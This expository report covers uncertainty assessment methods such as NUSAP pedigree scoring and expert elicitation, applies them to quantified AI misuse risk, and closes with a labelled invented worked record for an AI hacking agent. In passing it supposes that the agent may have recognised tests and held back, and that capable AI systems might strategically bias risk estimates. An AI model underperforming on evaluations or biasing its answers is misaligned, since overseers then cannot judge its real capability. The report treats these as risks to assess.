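Members of an EFSA working group tried NUSAP on the agency's 2008 melamine assessment. Benford and colleagues report that seven experts scored three inputs: the safe dose, the concentration of melamine in Chinese milk powder, and how much Chinese chocolate European children eat. Chocolate consumption was rated weakest, with median scores of 1 for both proxy and validation. It also had more influence on the result than the milk powder figure, the other weak input. The session was short, and Benford and colleagues call its results indicative only, but it identified chocolate consumption as an input that needed better data.

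*Uncertainty assessment using the NUSAP approach* (Bouwknegt and Havelaar, 2015) reports a longer trial, on an EFSA model that ranks combinations of plant foods and germs by the danger they pose to public health. Bouwknegt and Havelaar identified 16 sources of uncertainty in the model, all of them assumptions that its makers had stated or left implicit. At a workshop, experts scored these assumptions on criteria much like those used for the Dutch model chain. Bouwknegt and Havelaar found the method very helpful for seeing which assumptions mattered, but recommended training the experts and using consistent terms.

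Benford and colleagues conclude that NUSAP can help assessors decide which uncertainties to quantify first, and may be especially useful for describing those they cannot quantify. They also wanted EFSA to test it on more cases. NUSAP does not give the combined effect of all the uncertainties, so assessors need another method for that. The evidence for it so far is that it has found specific weak points and that its users thought it worthwhile. Nobody in these trials checked whether high-strength numbers later proved more accurate than low-strength ones.

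### Objections to the scores

The levels in a pedigree matrix have an order but no fixed distances between them. Averaging the scores treats the levels as equally spaced, so the step from speculation to an educated guess counts as much as the step from a small sample to a big one. For example, an input with scores of 4, 4, 0 and 0 has a strength of 0.50, and one with scores of 2, 2, 2 and 1 has a strength of 0.44. If level 2 were worth 3 points instead of 2, the second input's strength would be 0.63, higher than the first's. Benford and colleagues similarly object to taking medians across criteria and experts, which they say "lacks theoretical basis".

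The objection is correct, but it doesn't affect every comparison. In the paint study, the amount of imported paint scores higher than its VOC content on all four criteria, so the amount will come out stronger however many points each level is worth, as long as the levels stay in order. Analysts can easily check for this. When neither input is better on every criterion, they should not read much into a small difference in strength.

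An average can also hide a fatal weakness. Figures for industrial paint sales have a strength of 0.7, although almost nobody had checked them against independent data. If the paint producers' association that compiled them had made a systematic mistake, the good scores for method and empirical basis would not have revealed it. It is better to report all four scores and mark any zero that could by itself make the number worthless. Using the lowest score instead of the average, in keeping with the weak-link rule, would rate decent sales statistics the same as guesses about thinner, because 8 of the 12 inputs in the paint study scored 0 for validation.

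Raters also disagree, and PBL points out that the choice of experts can bias the result. In the energy workshop, van der Sluijs and colleagues had participants discuss each input and then score it individually. They plotted the lowest and highest scores for each criterion in a "kite diagram", coloured like a traffic light. Green extends up to the lowest score, amber covers the range from the lowest to the highest, and red covers the rest. If a single low score has shrunk the green area, a lighter shade shows how far green would extend without it. The diagram shows the disagreement but not its cause. In the melamine trial, some of the differences arose because members understood the criteria differently. Clarifying the wording should reduce those differences, whereas a real dispute about the evidence belongs in the report.

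Some analysts also convert the scores into numbers for a simulation. Databases for life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material to waste, do this by giving inputs with poor scores extra variance. Weak evidence then automatically widens the final range, but a score describes how someone produced a number, not how wrong the number is. An educated guess at how many companies train frontier AI models and one at how many groups would attempt a biological attack next year both get a 1 for empirical basis, even though the first is probably within a factor of two and the second could be out by a factor of 100.

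The conversion can work if analysts have many past estimates with known scores and have since learned the true values, because they can then measure how far off a typical "1" was. Assessors of catastrophic AI risk have no such collection. Costanza and colleagues called the grade a "simple and suggestive index, and not a measured quantity", and warned against using it in very precise calculations. It is safer to follow the order of the paint study, in which experts consider the weaknesses first and then choose a range wide enough to allow for them. Adding variance for the same weaknesses afterwards would count them twice.

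### Other ways of rating knowledge

The IPCC has a numerical likelihood scale, which EFSA adapted, and a separate confidence scale, which runs from "very low" to "very high" without numbers. IPCC authors choose a confidence level by rating how good the evidence is and how far experts agree, each on a three-point scale. Anthropic does something similar when it states its confidence next to a level of risk, but the IPCC has published what its terms mean.

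Members of the same EFSA working group tested a version of the confidence scale on melamine too. Benford and colleagues report that all six assessors rated the evidence "low to medium" and the agreement "high", but four then chose "medium to high" confidence and two chose "low to medium". They could differ because the IPCC leaves authors to judge how evidence and agreement combine. A fixed rule would have removed the difference, but EFSA rejects such rules unless someone can justify them. Confidence ratings also leave out how far wrong an estimate might be. Children's exposure was estimated to reach as much as 269% of the tolerable intake, and an official can't tell from "medium confidence" whether 500% is possible.

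Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk scientist, prefers to attach a rating of "strength of knowledge" to each probability. Under the criteria he published with Roger Flage in 2009, knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts agree, and scientists understand the phenomenon well. A serious failure on any one of these makes it weak, even if the others are met. Nearly everything about catastrophic AI risk would therefore be rated "weak", which would not help a developer choose which weakness to work on, and NUSAP's separate scores are better for that.

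Wilson and colleagues stress that strength of knowledge does not measure the quality of the assessors' work. A team may use sound methods and be open about its assumptions, yet have little data because little exists. Its knowledge is weak, but its assessment may be better than one that has more data but hides its assumptions. This distinction matters if an AI developer fears that honestly rating its knowledge as weak will look like an admission of carelessness.

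A recent proposal is to rate the decision-maker's understanding as well as the evidence. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that companies now decide under such time pressure, and with so many AI-written documents, that a polished safety case no longer proves that anyone understands it. They ask for two documents. An "Understanding Basis" explains why the available understanding is enough for the decision, including which simplifications the argument uses and whether they are close enough to the truth. In a "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker states what they understand themselves, what they take on trust from others and why, and what they do not understand.

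For each gap, the decision-maker asks how well they understand it and whether their decision depends on understanding it. These questions are close to the two axes of the diagnostic diagram, with understanding in place of strength. If an executive doesn't know how a particular test works but needs only its result, the gap is harmless. If they only partly understand an assumption that the whole case depends on, they must learn more, give a good reason for trusting someone else's judgement, or not decide.

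The statement could reveal a problem that a pedigree matrix misses, because a board that does not know what a number measures can misread it even when its scores are excellent. But Barrett and colleagues have tried the method only on paper, applying it to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code and to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They have designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding, such as defending the safety case without help from an AI, but have not yet given them to anyone. Executives might also learn to fill in the statement as routinely as they now sign safety cases, so the tests will need an examiner who is able to fail an executive.

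## What quantified AI risk models show and omit

A pedigree score rates how people produced a number, so it is little help when a developer describes a risk only as "very low". A few research groups have put numbers on AI risks, and the most detailed attempt so far concerns cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much economic damage attackers would do each year with AI systems of different abilities. The lead authors work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management.

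### From benchmark scores to dollars

The team modelled nine scenarios, each combining a kind of attacker, a target and a method. They range from an amateur who diverts company invoices, through data theft and ransomware, to state-backed sabotage of power grids and espionage. In each scenario, the yearly harm is the product of four factors:

harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

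The best-documented scenario is ransomware against small companies. For attacks without AI, the team assumed 10 criminal groups making 200 attempts each, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success, which comes to roughly $102 million a year. The chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, such as getting into the network and encrypting the files, because the attack fails if any step fails.

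The team estimated the factors at three levels of AI capability. At the baseline, AI gives attackers no real help. The "state of the art" level represents the best models of October 2025, which could solve 55% of Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and 12.5% of BountyBench (40 real software flaws). At the "saturated" level, AI can solve everything in both tests. Today's models are probably much closer to the saturated level than the 2025 models were.

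No data connect a benchmark score to the number of ransomware gangs, so the team asked people to estimate the relationship. The team ranked the tasks in each of the two benchmarks by difficulty and chose five from each. For each chosen task, estimators imagined an AI system that could do it and all the easier ones, then estimated each factor. Some pairings of benchmark and factor are sensible. For example, BountyBench includes breaking into public-facing software, which is how these gangs get in. Others are less plausible, and the team accepts that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

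Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached provided estimates for the scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated again. Each expert had to supply 50 sets of answers, and repeating this for every scenario would have taken too long. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five security experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

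A computer then fitted a curve to each answer and combined the curves by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, it picked one estimator at random, drew a value for every factor from that estimator's curves, and multiplied the values. Using one estimator per run is a good choice because someone who expects many attackers may also expect high damage, and mixing different people's answers would make very high totals look rarer than they should.

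### The totals

The team also ran the simulated experts on small-company ransomware, with these results for total yearly harm:

| AI capability | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile | 95th divided by 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art, October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |
| Saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion | 96 |

(The baseline of $102 million is a simple product of best guesses, so it isn't directly comparable with the most likely values here.)

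The human experts expected AI to add much more harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The choice of who makes the estimates can therefore affect the result more than the AI system's capability does, since going from the 2025 level to the saturated level only about doubles the most likely total in the table.

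In seven of the nine scenarios, 2025 AI increased the expected harm. The team had selected scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so this proportion can't be generalized to all cybercrime. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm fell. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The simulated experts also failed to reproduce the lopsided ranges in the baseline. For example, if damage is most likely to be $1 million but could reach $20 million, the average is well above $1 million. Replacing that range with $0.5–1.5 million lowers the average, even if the estimator has no reason to think that AI makes attacks less harmful.

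### Wider distributions at higher capability

In almost every scenario, the distribution of total harm became wider and flatter as AI capability rose. This could be because people know less about attackers with better AI than anyone has yet used, but a distribution also widens when all its values increase. For example, doubling every figure in a forecast quadruples its variance, even though the forecaster knows as much as before.

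In the table, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles grows from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion, but the ratio between them halves. The simulated experts were therefore more certain, in relative terms, about the AI system that nobody had seen.

The human experts' estimates are better evidence than the simulated experts' that ignorance grows with capability. When the team rescaled the distributions for small-company ransomware to remove differences in size, the human experts' tails still became heavier at each higher level of capability. The simulated experts' tails showed no such pattern. Since the simulated experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios, the wider distributions there may reflect larger totals more than greater ignorance.

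### What the Borgonovo index measures

The team also wanted to know which of the four factors was responsible for the spread. They used an index named after the risk analyst Emanuele Borgonovo, which measures how much the distribution of the result would change, on average, if someone learned the true value of one input:

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ | f(y) − f(y | xᵢ) | dy ]

Here f(y) is the distribution of total harm y, f(y | xᵢ) is the distribution after learning that factor i has the value xᵢ, and E is the average over the factor's possible values. The index is 0 if learning the factor's value would not change the distribution of harm. For a continuous quantity such as harm in dollars, it is 1 if the factor alone determines the total harm.

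Suppose there will be either 100 or 1,000 successful attacks, each costing either $10,000 or $100,000, with even odds in both cases. The total is then $1 million (25% probability), $10 million (50%) or $100 million (25%). If someone learns that there will be 100 attacks, the probabilities become 50%, 50% and 0%. The changes are 25, 0 and 25 percentage points, and the index is half their sum, or 0.25. The number of attacks and the cost of each one have the same index, and learning either still leaves a tenfold range in the total. Unlike a variance decomposition, the index reflects the whole distribution, which is useful when a few extreme values dominate.

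Murray and colleagues found that no single factor explained the spread in total harm, and concluded that all four contribute to a similar degree. If so, a developer could not remove most of the uncertainty by studying just one factor well, such as how often attacks succeed.

The index covers only the factors the team allowed to vary. The team assumed that attackers have full access to an unrestricted AI system, so access contributes nothing to the spread, although it was the most influential input in the network-attack calculation by Anterola and colleagues. The simulation may also make the factors look more alike than they are. Each run uses one estimator's answers, so the number of attackers in a run is a clue to whose answers it uses, and therefore to the damage.

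### Sorting the uncertainty by kind

The published distributions describe the estimators' uncertainty about the average yearly harm, but not chance variation from one year to the next. The team in effect ran the outer loop of a two-level simulation and replaced the inner loop with its average.

Chance variation around the average hardly matters for common attacks. With 2,000 attempts a year and a 6.4% chance of success, about 128 succeed on average, and chance typically moves that number by about 11 if the attempts are independent. That is tiny compared with a range whose top is 199 times its bottom. For rare attacks, however, an average does not distinguish a small regular loss from a slim chance of a huge one, which was Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a decision-maker might prefer to know the probability that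 harm exceeds a given amount, and that experts find it hard to allow for extreme damage when they give a range around an average.

The distributions include the estimators' ignorance, both in the width of each person's range and in the differences between people. Those ranges are only partly trustworthy. Experts who take disagreement seriously should give wider ranges when their best guess is far from everyone else's, but the correlation between range width and distance from the other guesses averaged only 0.38, and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. One expert gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however hard, and another gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing.

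The simulation only partly accounts for dependence between the steps of an attack, because it draws each step separately once the estimator and the benchmark score are fixed. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the usual assumption of independence is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack succeeds only if all six of its steps do, and AI might give attackers either a 20% or an 80% chance at each step, with even odds. The attack's chance of success averages 1.6% if the steps are independent, but 13% if the chance is either 20% at every step or 80% at every step. Modelling these dependencies takes a lot of work, since even ten factors have 45 pairs.

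Other uncertainties are not in the distributions at all, because the models omit some harms, including deaths and any kind of attack that nobody has yet tried. The team gives the example of amateurs attacking a uranium-processing plant. The baseline number of such attacks is zero, so multiplying it cannot produce a useful forecast. Scenario-led methods suit such cases better.

The structure of the model is also uncertain. Each modelled attack follows one route, every step either succeeds or fails, and defenders never improve their defences in response. Workshop participants suggested that many current models are in effect lower bounds because they cover so few scenarios. This fairly describes the total over nine scenarios, but not the estimate for each one. Leaving out better defences and limits on access makes a scenario's estimate too high, leaving out alternative routes makes it too low,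 and nobody knows which error is larger.

The estimators may also share the same mistakes. One language model played all five personas, so their estimates are not independent, and their close agreement may only reflect the model's training. Jackson and colleagues call it circular to use AI systems to help estimate the danger from AI systems, and add that more capable systems might strategically bias their answers.

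### Asking panels about the whole outcome

Other researchers ask people directly for the probability of a disaster instead of modelling a chain of factors. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, between 34 and 163 of the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the panel gave a 21% chance that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks will cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments take no new precautions, and a 12% chance if they take cost-effective ones.

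The 95% interval around the 21% runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, but it describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not disagreement among its members. If half of a 100-person panel answered 2% and half answered 40%, the average would be 21% and the interval would run from about 17% to 25%, although nobody's answer would lie inside it. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record.

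The figure also depends heavily on the definition and on who answers. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million. Their own definition does not require a single event, so an expert could count years of ordinary cybercrime towards the $100 billion. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do.

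A narrower question avoids some of these problems. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, from July 2025, collected estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, these participants estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Leading models have since scored higher than expert virologists on a test of this kind, so at least part of that condition no longer looks hypothetical.

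Even if the 1.5% applied in each of five years, the total would be at most 7.5%, about a third of the 21% in the larger survey. Both figures can be reasonable, because the survey also covered cyberattacks, other weapons and financial losses. But a board that saw only "21%" and "1.5%" might think the experts disagreed by a factor of fourteen on the same question.

### Checks against what happened

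Forecasts of some steps leading to a catastrophe are easier to check than forecasts of the catastrophe itself. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site tested in a randomised trial how access to language models affects people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions of the trial's results with the actual results. "Superforecasters", people with a strong record on other questions, were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028.

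This is useful evidence about who should estimate such steps, but the participants thought laboratory skill was only loosely connected to epidemics. They predicted that if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, an outbreak would become only twice as likely. Their forecasts of the risk also moved closer together, but some of this may have been imitation, because they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial results.

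Murray and colleagues checked their ransomware baseline against past payments. Their figures imply that 100 criminals collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If the roughly 3,000 people in the business earned at the same rate, the total would be $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis recorded worldwide for 2024. This makes the baseline more credible, but it could still contain errors that cancel out, such as overestimating the number of attempts and underestimating their success rate. The check also does not test the estimates of what AI adds.

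### Useful numbers and false precision

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find where they disagree. Their own study supports this, because the human and simulated experts agreed about the chances of success but disagreed about the number of attackers. Nobody would have known that if both had just called the risk "high". Numbers also let people combine separate pieces of evidence and replace one estimate when a trial produces a better one.

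There is also evidence for the charge of false precision. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can compress uncertainty and mislead people who use them to compare different kinds of risk. Workshop participants doubted that detailed models were worthwhile with such poor data, and preferred estimates to the nearest order of magnitude. Even the historical inputs to the cyber model are uncertain, yet an appendix lists the cost of recovering from an attack to a hundredth of a cent. For the average ransom payment, one company reported about $550,000 in early 2025, while another reported $2.73 million for 2024.

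Rounding would remove the hundredths of a cent, but the defenders would still be missing from the model. The more serious false precision is treating a range as complete when it covers only the estimators' uncertainty about a fixed set of factors. A developer can avoid this by naming the estimators next to the range and listing what the range leaves out.

Supporters argue that models can rank risks or precautions correctly even when the dollar figures are wrong. Jackson and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the cyber study, point out that two models may disagree about the damage but agree on which precaution is best. That is plausible when separate teams build the models. The ranking of the nine cyber scenarios has weaker support because it relies on one language model's answers, and in two scenarios the shape of that model's ranges helped reverse the direction of the effect.

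They also suggest averaging several models, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can give more weight to the models that did best last week, but AI risk has no comparable record, so the weights would also depend on judgement. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain events. Such guarantees would reduce the need for precise estimates of the worst outcomes, but AI developers cannot yet give them because they barely understand how their systems work internally.

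Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but rough figures can still settle some questions. Under the model's assumptions, ransomware against small companies probably could not cost $100 billion a year, since even twenty times the highest figure in the table is under $60 billion. Whether it would cost more than $1 billion is unclear, because the simulated experts' range extends above and below that amount, and the human experts expected more harm than the simulated ones. On that question, a regulator would learn more by finding out why the two groups disagree about the number of attackers than by running the simulation again.

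## A complete uncertainty record for one threat model

Simulations like the one by Murray and colleagues require a research team and dozens of estimates. A developer deciding whether to release a single product needs something smaller. The record in this section covers one threat model, in which criminals use an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) to break into more mid-sized organisations each year than they otherwise would. The developer, the agent, its tests and every figure in the record are invented, but the studies named in the discussion are real.

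### The question of interest

The record opens with a question:

> If the developer sells the agent to the public throughout 2027 with its present safeguards, will criminals carry out over 1,000 more serious intrusions into mid-sized organisations in the EU that year than they would without it?

A "mid-sized" organisation has 250 to 2,500 employees. An intrusion is "serious" if it stops the organisation's main work for at least a day or exposes the personal data of at least 10,000 people. In the imagined year without the agent, criminals still have every other AI model that was public on 1 January 2027.

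The board has decided in advance to approve general release only if the probability of a "yes" is below 20%, and otherwise to restrict the agent to vetted customers. A real board might well be stricter.

### The inputs, most influential first

The assessors calculate the expected number of extra intrusions as

extra = N × a × g × t

*N* is the number of serious intrusions that would occur in 2027 without the agent, which the assessors estimate from incident reports. The factor *a* is the share of these intrusions that would come from groups able to use the agent despite its safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor of this kind to their own model. The assessors estimate *a* from a survey of the developer's security staff, whose answers ranged from 4% to 15%.

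The other two inputs come from tests. In a controlled study, 300 professional testers tried to break into a practice network that nobody was defending. With the agent, 120 of 150 reached the inner network, against 60 of 150 without it, so the gain g is 100%. The last input, t, is the part of that gain that remains when defenders fight back. For this the assessors use a benchmark, in which the agent working alone succeeded in 80 of 100 runs without defenders and 40 of 100 with them. The central estimate is

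2,000 × 0.10 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 100 extra intrusions

| Source of uncertainty | Central value | Range | Extra intrusions across the range | Kind | Probability of exceeding the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of intrusions by groups that can use the agent (a) | 10% | 2–25% | 20–250 | Ignorance | Less than 5% |
| Gain on an undefended network (g) | 100% | 40–150% | 40–150 | Ignorance | Less than 4% |
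| Part of the gain that survives defenders (t) | 0.5 | 0.3–0.8 | 60–160 | Ignorance | Less than 3% |
| Intrusions without the agent (N) | 2,000 | 1,600–2,500 | 80–125 | Both | Less than 2% |
| Luck in how many attempts succeed | None | Up to 250 more than expected | Not applicable | Chance | Less than 1% |

The fourth column shows how much the result changes when one input varies across its range and the others stay at their central values. The assessors label the first three inputs "ignorance" because each has a single true value for 2027. Chance affected the testers' results, but a larger study would reduce that uncertainty. N involves both kinds of uncertainty, because nobody can know what every criminal group will do next year and the records of past years are incomplete. Murray and colleagues point out that the records have gaps because attackers publish little and victims sometimes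 keep quiet to protect their reputations.

A study of 300 testers is much larger than usual. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 penetration testers, people who break into systems with the owners' permission, in 20 matched pairs. Each tester worked for eight hours. Of the 20 testers with an AI model, 13 obtained results on the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without one. The ratio is 4.3, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 13 if the two groups are treated as independent. A developer with only that study would have to enter a far wider range for g.

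### A bound for the conclusion

The assessors combine the inputs with the bounds method that EFSA recommends. If all four are within their ranges, the expected number of extra intrusions is at most

2,500 × 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 750

The actual number could still exceed 1,000 by bad luck. If intrusions were independent, chance would typically move a total of 750 by about 27. Criminals often use one software flaw against many victims, however, so the assessors suppose that intrusions come in batches of ten. Chance then typically moves the total by about 87, and 1,000 is nearly three times that distance away. They allow 1% for this. The answer can be "yes" only if an input exceeds its range or luck is that bad, so

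P(more than 1,000 extra) < 5% + 4% + 3% + 2% + 1% = 15%

The 15% is an upper bound, and the real probability may be much lower. Suppose the assessors give each input a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that multiply, and keep the same central values and the same probabilities of exceeding the top of each range. The probability that the expected number exceeds 1,000 is then well under 1% if the inputs are independent, and about 2% if they all rise together. Those figures depend on the shape of each distribution far beyond the range anyone has data for. A developer can publish them as a supplement, but the 15% should remain the headline figure because it needs fewer assumptions and is already low enough for the board's decision.

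### What the 15% leaves out

The assessors could not put even a rough probability on three further uncertainties. The entries describe the effect of each one without indicating its size, as EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* requires.

| Unquantified uncertainty | Effect on the result | Why there is no number | Assumption | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who have never attempted an intrusion may start | Raises it; the calculation only scales up existing crime | No past cases, and no assessor could rule out any value | No newcomers | A trial with untrained volunteers |
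| The agent may have recognised the tests and held back | Raises g or t | Assessors disagree about whether training could produce this | It did its best | Tests that it cannot tell from ordinary work |
| Defenders may use the agent to find and fix flaws | Lowers N or t | No customers yet | They do not | A survey of customers after three months |

The conclusion in the summary is therefore conditional:

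> If no new attackers emerge, the tests showed the agent's full capability, and defenders don't use it, there is less than a 15% probability that general release will add more than 1,000 serious intrusions in 2027.

The assumption about newcomers is the most doubtful, because an agent that does most of the work would appeal to untrained people. The assessors cannot say how many newcomers there will be, but they can tell the board that 900 would be enough to matter, since that would bring the total to 1,000 if the central estimate of 100 is right.

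Some evidence, such as how testers got past a safeguard, will be too sensitive to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends giving such details to an independent body and publishing a statement from that body. The same arrangement would work for evidence about intrusions.

### What would change the conclusion

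McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to state what would falsify their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions before seeing the results. It is much harder to explain away an awkward finding when the company has already written down what it would mean. The record lists four such findings:

- Outsiders test the customer checks, and the assessors can no longer put the probability that a exceeds 25% below 10%. The sum then reaches 20%, so the record no longer supports general release.
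- Someone publishes a reliable way round the safeguards, or steals the model's weights. The share a could then approach 100%, and the central estimate would rise from 100 to 1,000.
- A repeat of the controlled study with better tools raises the top of the range for g to 200%. The four upper limits then multiply to 1,000 and leave no room for luck.
- Outsiders find the checks stronger than the staff thought, and the top of the range for a falls to 10%. The limits then multiply to only 300, and the board could consider a stricter threshold than 1,000.

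Either the first or the third finding would leave the assessors unable to show that the true probability is below 20%. Under the board's rule, that is enough to restrict access, even though neither finding would show that the probability is above 20%.

### The expiry date

The assessors date the record 15 December 2026 and set it to expire on 15 April 2027, although the question covers the whole year. It expires sooner if the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards, or if one of the first three findings above occurs. Once the record expires, its conclusion becomes "inconclusive" until someone renews the record, so that an old reassurance doesn't stay in force only because nobody had time to review it.

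Four months is a judgement based on how fast the field moves. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, the length grows by a factor of 1.8 in four months and nearly 6 in a year.

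The agent can become more capable as users find better ways to work with it, and developers often update a model without renaming it. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it, which no model had done before. Better rivals do not improve the agent itself, but once criminals can get equally good agents elsewhere, withholding this one prevents less harm. The number of extra intrusions could therefore fall even while the total rises.

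### A pedigree matrix for AI evidence

The ranges do not show that one input rests on a large experiment and another on staff opinion. NUSAP's pedigree scores could show this, but the matrix that PBL reproduces was made for pollution data. It does not cover two common weaknesses of AI evidence: testers may not have brought out the model's full ability, and the model may have changed since the test. The matrix below is an untested proposal.

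| Score | Closeness to the real quantity | Empirical basis | Effort to elicit full ability | Outside validation | Independence of the assessor | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The quantity itself | Large controlled study or many direct measurements | Best tools, no safeguards, budget raised until results level off | Outsiders repeated it, and real events agree | Outside body with full access, free to publish | Exact current version |
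| 3 | A close substitute | Small controlled study or field data | Strong tools and a large budget, but results still rising | Outsiders repeated it | Outside body with limits on access or publication | Earlier version of the same model |
| 2 | Related, but different | Indirect measurements | Standard tools and a fixed budget | Agrees with related outside data | Company team that reports separately | Previous model, under six months old |
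| 1 | Weakly related | Educated guess | A few simple prompts | Informal outside comments | Company team under the same managers | Model six to twelve months old |
| 0 | No clear relation | Speculation | None, or not stated | None | The people who built what is being tested | Over a year old, or version unknown |

For evidence about safeguards, the fourth column covers how hard testers tried to get past them.

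Closeness comes first because a good score on the wrong measure can mislead badly. Yu and colleagues also let an AI agent attack their practice network alone. It earned 76 points for the weaknesses it found, compared with averages of 66 for people with AI help and 27 for people without. Assessors who used points to measure serious intrusions would have rated the agent above the average assisted human, even though it never got into the internal network.

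The record includes a column on effort because tests with a fixed computing budget can systematically understate what an agent can do, as AISI found in several kinds of task. The age limits are strict because a year-old result is also a poor guide to the newest model's ability. AISI reports that on its simulated company network, with the same budget for each model, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

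### Scoring the three kinds of evidence

The assessors score each piece of evidence before they settle its range. With six criteria, the highest possible total is 24.

| Evidence | Input | Closeness | Empirical | Effort | Validation | Independence | Age | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled uplift study | g | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18/24 = 0.75 |
| Benchmark | t | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 14/24 = 0.58 |
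| Staff survey | a | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8/24 = 0.33 |

An outside laboratory ran the uplift study with strong tools, but the study took so long that the developer had updated the agent before it ended. The benchmark is current and has plenty of runs, but it measures the agent alone rather than people using it, and the developer's evaluation team ran it on a fixed budget. The gap between 0.75 and 0.58 should be given little weight because the benchmark is more recent but worse on four other criteria.

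The survey is plainly the weakest. It scores well for closeness, because a survey can ask for almost exactly the quantity needed, and for age, because it concerns the present safeguards. But it gets three zeros because the respondents built those safeguards, nobody had seriously tried to break them, and no outside data supported the answers. After seeing the zeros, the assessors widened the range for *a* from the staff's 4–15% to 2–25%.

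Real surveys also have trouble detecting what controlled studies record. Yu and colleagues asked 167 people with penetration-testing experience about their use of AI. Among those who mostly gave a model a goal and let it work, 43% named straying outside the permitted targets or safety limits as a main problem. In the controlled study, all 20 AI users started by working this way, and recordings showed 15 of them straying outside the permitted targets. The figures are not directly comparable because survey respondents could name only two problems, but people may also fail to notice what a recording shows.

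The survey's weakness matters because *a* is the most influential input. With the lognormal distributions used above, *a* accounts for about 70% of the variance in the logarithm of the result, and it is the only input in the danger zone of the diagnostic diagram. *N* doesn't need a score for this purpose because it contributes only about 3% of that variance.

The developer should therefore next pay outsiders to try to get past the customer checks. If done well, this testing could raise the scores for empirical basis, effort and independence to 3 and validation to 2, which would raise the strength from 0.33 to 0.75. Repeating the uplift study would cost more and would not address the main doubt. Murray and colleagues would ideally use controlled studies to measure every quantity directly, but they accept that some would be too expensive or impossible. Such studies can also only test AI systems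 that already exist.

### The one-sentence alternative

The developer could have summarised the same evidence in one sentence: "The risk is low, with moderate confidence." That might even be a fair description. With the full record, the reader also learns

- what the risk is: over 1,000 extra serious intrusions in one year, in a defined group of organisations
- how probable it is at most, and which limit the board compared that with
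- that most of the doubt is ignorance, which research could reduce, and that luck adds little
- which piece of evidence is weakest, and that the conclusion depends on it
- which assumptions the 15% needs, and what the assessors could not judge
- which findings would overturn the conclusion, and when to stop relying on it.

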